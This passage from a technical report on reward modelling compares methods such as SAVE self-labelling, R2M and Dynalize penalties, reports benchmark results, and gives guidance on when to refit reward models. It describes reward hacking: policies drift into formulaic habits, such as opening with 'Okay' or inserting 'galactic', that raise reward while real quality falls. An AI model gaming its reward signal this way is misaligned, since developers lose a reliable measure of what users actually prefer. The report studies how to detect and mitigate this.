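New information about human preference could reach the reward model through the hidden states. The original developers of the policies in these experiments had already given them preference training, from which the policies may have learned things the reward model had not. But the reward model still labels the pairs in step 4. If its scores favour long answers, the updates will teach the added module to find signs of length in the hidden states too. The term that widens score differences would strengthen the same bias. Huang and colleagues argue that this term doesn't amplify random noise on average, but their argument doesn't cover an error that is in the same direction on every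 prompt.

Linking the reward model to the policy, as R2M does, also makes the reward model less independent, because its scores change whenever the policy's hidden states do. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, using a frozen judge avoided most of the damage from early labelling errors.

### Training on the reward model's own scores

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, train the whole reward model on its own scores of new rollouts. Their method, SAVE, adds a second output to the reward model that estimates the average score of the policy's responses to a prompt. It then repeats these steps:

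1. Sample a group of responses and score them.
2. Subtract the estimated average from each score.
3. Drop responses close to the average. The cut-off is strict at first and loosens during training.
4. Treat responses above the average as good and those below it as bad, and skip prompts that have only one kind left.
5. Update the reward model to push the good responses' scores above the estimated average and the bad ones' below it.
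6. Correct the estimated average, rescore the responses and update the policy.

A reward model can't learn anything about a pair from labels it generates itself. The slope of the preference loss, given earlier, is $\sigma(u) - q$, where $u$ is the reward model's score gap and $q$ is the share of labels that favour the higher-scored response. If the label is the reward model's own predicted probability, then $q = \sigma(u)$, so the slope is zero and the pair doesn't change the model. If the reward model's higher-scored response is always labelled as preferred, then $q = 1$ and training keeps widening the gap, even when the ranking is wrong.

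In the earlier example, the reward model scores the confident-sounding answer half a point above the plain one, although most people prefer the plain one. Training the reward model on its own choice might widen that gap to two points. SAVE uses a different loss, but it also moves scores further in the direction they already lean. Subtracting the prompt's average score doesn't help, because the confident answer still scores above it.

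A reward model retrained on its own labels can improve only if what it learns from some pairs corrects its ranking of others. Suppose it usually recognises a clear explanation but makes random mistakes. Clear explanations will still be more common among the responses it labels as good, so retraining can strengthen its preference for clarity and improve its ranking of pairs it had got wrong. But if the model also has a length bias, long answers will be more common among those responses too, and retraining will also strengthen its preference for length.

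Wang and colleagues tested SAVE with two policies and a reward model of three billion parameters. These are its accuracies on six benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Before | More training on existing preference data | SAVE, Qwen2.5-3B policy | SAVE, Qwen3-4B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 93.0 | 93.1 | 93.6 | 93.9 |
| RewardBench 2 | 74.7 | 75.3 | 76.0 | 76.1 |
| RM-Bench | 80.0 | 80.6 | 82.1 | 82.3 |
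| PPE Preference | 68.4 | 68.5 | 67.5 | 68.6 |
| PPE Correctness | 70.7 | 71.0 | 71.1 | 71.2 |
| JudgeBench | 69.2 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 71.4 |
| Average | 76.0 | 76.4 | 76.7 | 77.3 |

Scores on PPE Preference, which uses people's votes between chatbot responses, barely rose with one policy and fell with the other. One of the largest gains was on RM-Bench, which tests whether style misleads a reward model. Self-training may therefore reduce some systematic errors, presumably when the reward model has already learned something that contradicts them. The results are weak evidence that the model learned more about what people prefer.

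The improvement also depends on the details of the method. Pairing each prompt's highest-scored response with its lowest, the usual rule for building DPO pairs, left the average at 76.0 or 76.1. Using the group's actual average score instead of the learned estimate lowered it to about 69. Ackermann and colleagues found that an earlier method that also adds synthetic labels to the policy's responses did worse than ordinary PPO in three of four settings.

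The improved reward model trained better policies. For the larger policy, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 51.7% with the original reward model and 53.3% when SAVE updated the reward model during training. A fresh policy trained on the finished reward model reached 54.2%. That 2.5-point gain over the original is within the margin of error for two separate samples of 805 prompts. But the smaller policy also improved, from 16.3% to 20.2%, and the larger one improved on Arena-Hard, from 30.2% to 33.9%, so chance is unlikely to explain all of the gains. Language models judged these comparisons, and the paper includes no human evaluation.

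In the same experiments, R2M raised the two policies' win rates by only 1.1 and 0.3 points. Its advantage may depend on the policy and reward model.

### Retraining on discovered faults

If a developer can list the faults a policy has learned to exploit, an obvious remedy is to train the reward model to reject them. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas et al., 2026) tested this on a model that writes replies to people in counselling, using a reward model trained on preferences from clinical psychologists.

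Training on the reward model alone produced overoptimisation. The reward kept rising, but the policy's score on MindEval peaked at 3.69 and then fell to about 3.39. MindEval is a test of simulated counselling conversations, marked from 1 to 6. The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. In a parallel experiment on creative writing, nearly every story ended up containing the word "galactic".

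The researchers built a system called Dynalize to find such faults during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour. It can add one habit at a time to a list of penalties. A smaller model checks every new response against the list, and the system subtracts half a point for each listed habit it finds. The system removes a penalty when the policy no longer triggers it.

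For the retraining test, the researchers used the list to build about 15,000 new preference pairs without human labelling. In each pair, the preferred response had no listed fault and a high score from the original reward model, while the rejected one had at least one listed fault. They added these pairs to the original 30,000 or so and trained a new reward model.

The new reward model did not prevent reward hacking. In a fresh run, the MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. The faults were mostly different from those in the first run, which suggests that retraining had corrected many of the old ones but left others that the policy could exploit. Accuracy on test pairs had barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%, so it did not indicate that hacking would recur. This was one retraining in one setting, so it doesn't rule out better results from repeated updates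 or new human labels.

The penalties worked better because the list could change during training:

| Task and measure | Reward model alone, best | Reward model alone, late in training | With penalties, best | With penalties, late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, MindEval (1 to 6) | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Creative writing, EQ-Bench (0 to 100) | 58.9 | 56.0 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

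Scores with penalties still fell slightly from their peak, so the method slowed the decline but did not stop it. Part of the gain in counselling is unsurprising, because one of MindEval's five criteria lowers scores for formulaic replies, which the penalties target. Scores on that criterion improved most, but the other four also rose. The language model that proposed the penalties also judged the main results, but two other judges rescored the same conversations and found gains at least as large. Penalties also helped when combined with the retrained reward model.

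Unlike SAVE, Dynalize uses judgments from outside the reward model, with another language model determining what counts as a fault. It can therefore correct a systematic error, but only if that model detects the error and it has already appeared in the policy's responses. Baldo and colleagues used reinforcement learning, but in iterative DPO a developer could subtract the penalties before choosing each pair. A response with a score of 1.2 and two faults could then rank below a clean response with a score of 0.6. None of these experiments tested that version.

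### How often to update

Label cost limits the total number of comparisons a developer can collect, but has less effect on how to divide them among updates. Labelling costs the same for ten updates with 1,000 labels each as for two with 5,000, and if the developer pools all the labels, both schedules end with the same number. More frequent updates use fresher responses, but they require more training runs, and the first reward models have less data. Each additional stage also adds less. By the earlier estimate based on Gao and colleagues' formula, going from four stages to eight adds only as much as going from two to four.

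Very frequent updates can also disrupt training. Ackermann and colleagues got better results from refitting the reward model after 100,000 training samples than after 25,000 or 50,000. They suspect that PPO needs time after each change to relearn its estimates of expected reward. DPO doesn't estimate expected reward, so this reason for waiting doesn't apply to it.

To judge when new labels are likely to be useful, the developer should measure the policy's KL divergence from the policies whose responses are in the reward model's training data. No single threshold works in every case. The first policy in the four-round simulation collapsed after about 200 nats, while the legal reasoning model described earlier was already losing accuracy below 0.01 nats.

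Developers should decide whether to replace the reward model based on its on-policy accuracy. They can measure this without extra labels by testing the old reward model on each new batch of comparisons before adding the batch to the training pool. They should keep a few hundred pairs from the batch out of the pool to test the replacement.

| Movement since the last labelled responses | On-policy accuracy | Next step |
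|---|---|---|
| Small | Steady | Keep the reward model and save the labels for a later round |
| Small | Lower | Read the highest-scored responses for a new fault, and check whether the responses have become too alike to rank |
| Large | Steady | Keep the reward model, but also have people judge some best-against-worst pairs |
| Large | Lower | Refit on all comparisons, old and new, and replace the reward model if the new one does better on the pairs kept aside |

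After replacing the reward model, the developer should resume training from a checkpoint saved before the policy's quality began to fall, or from the initial policy if no such checkpoint exists.
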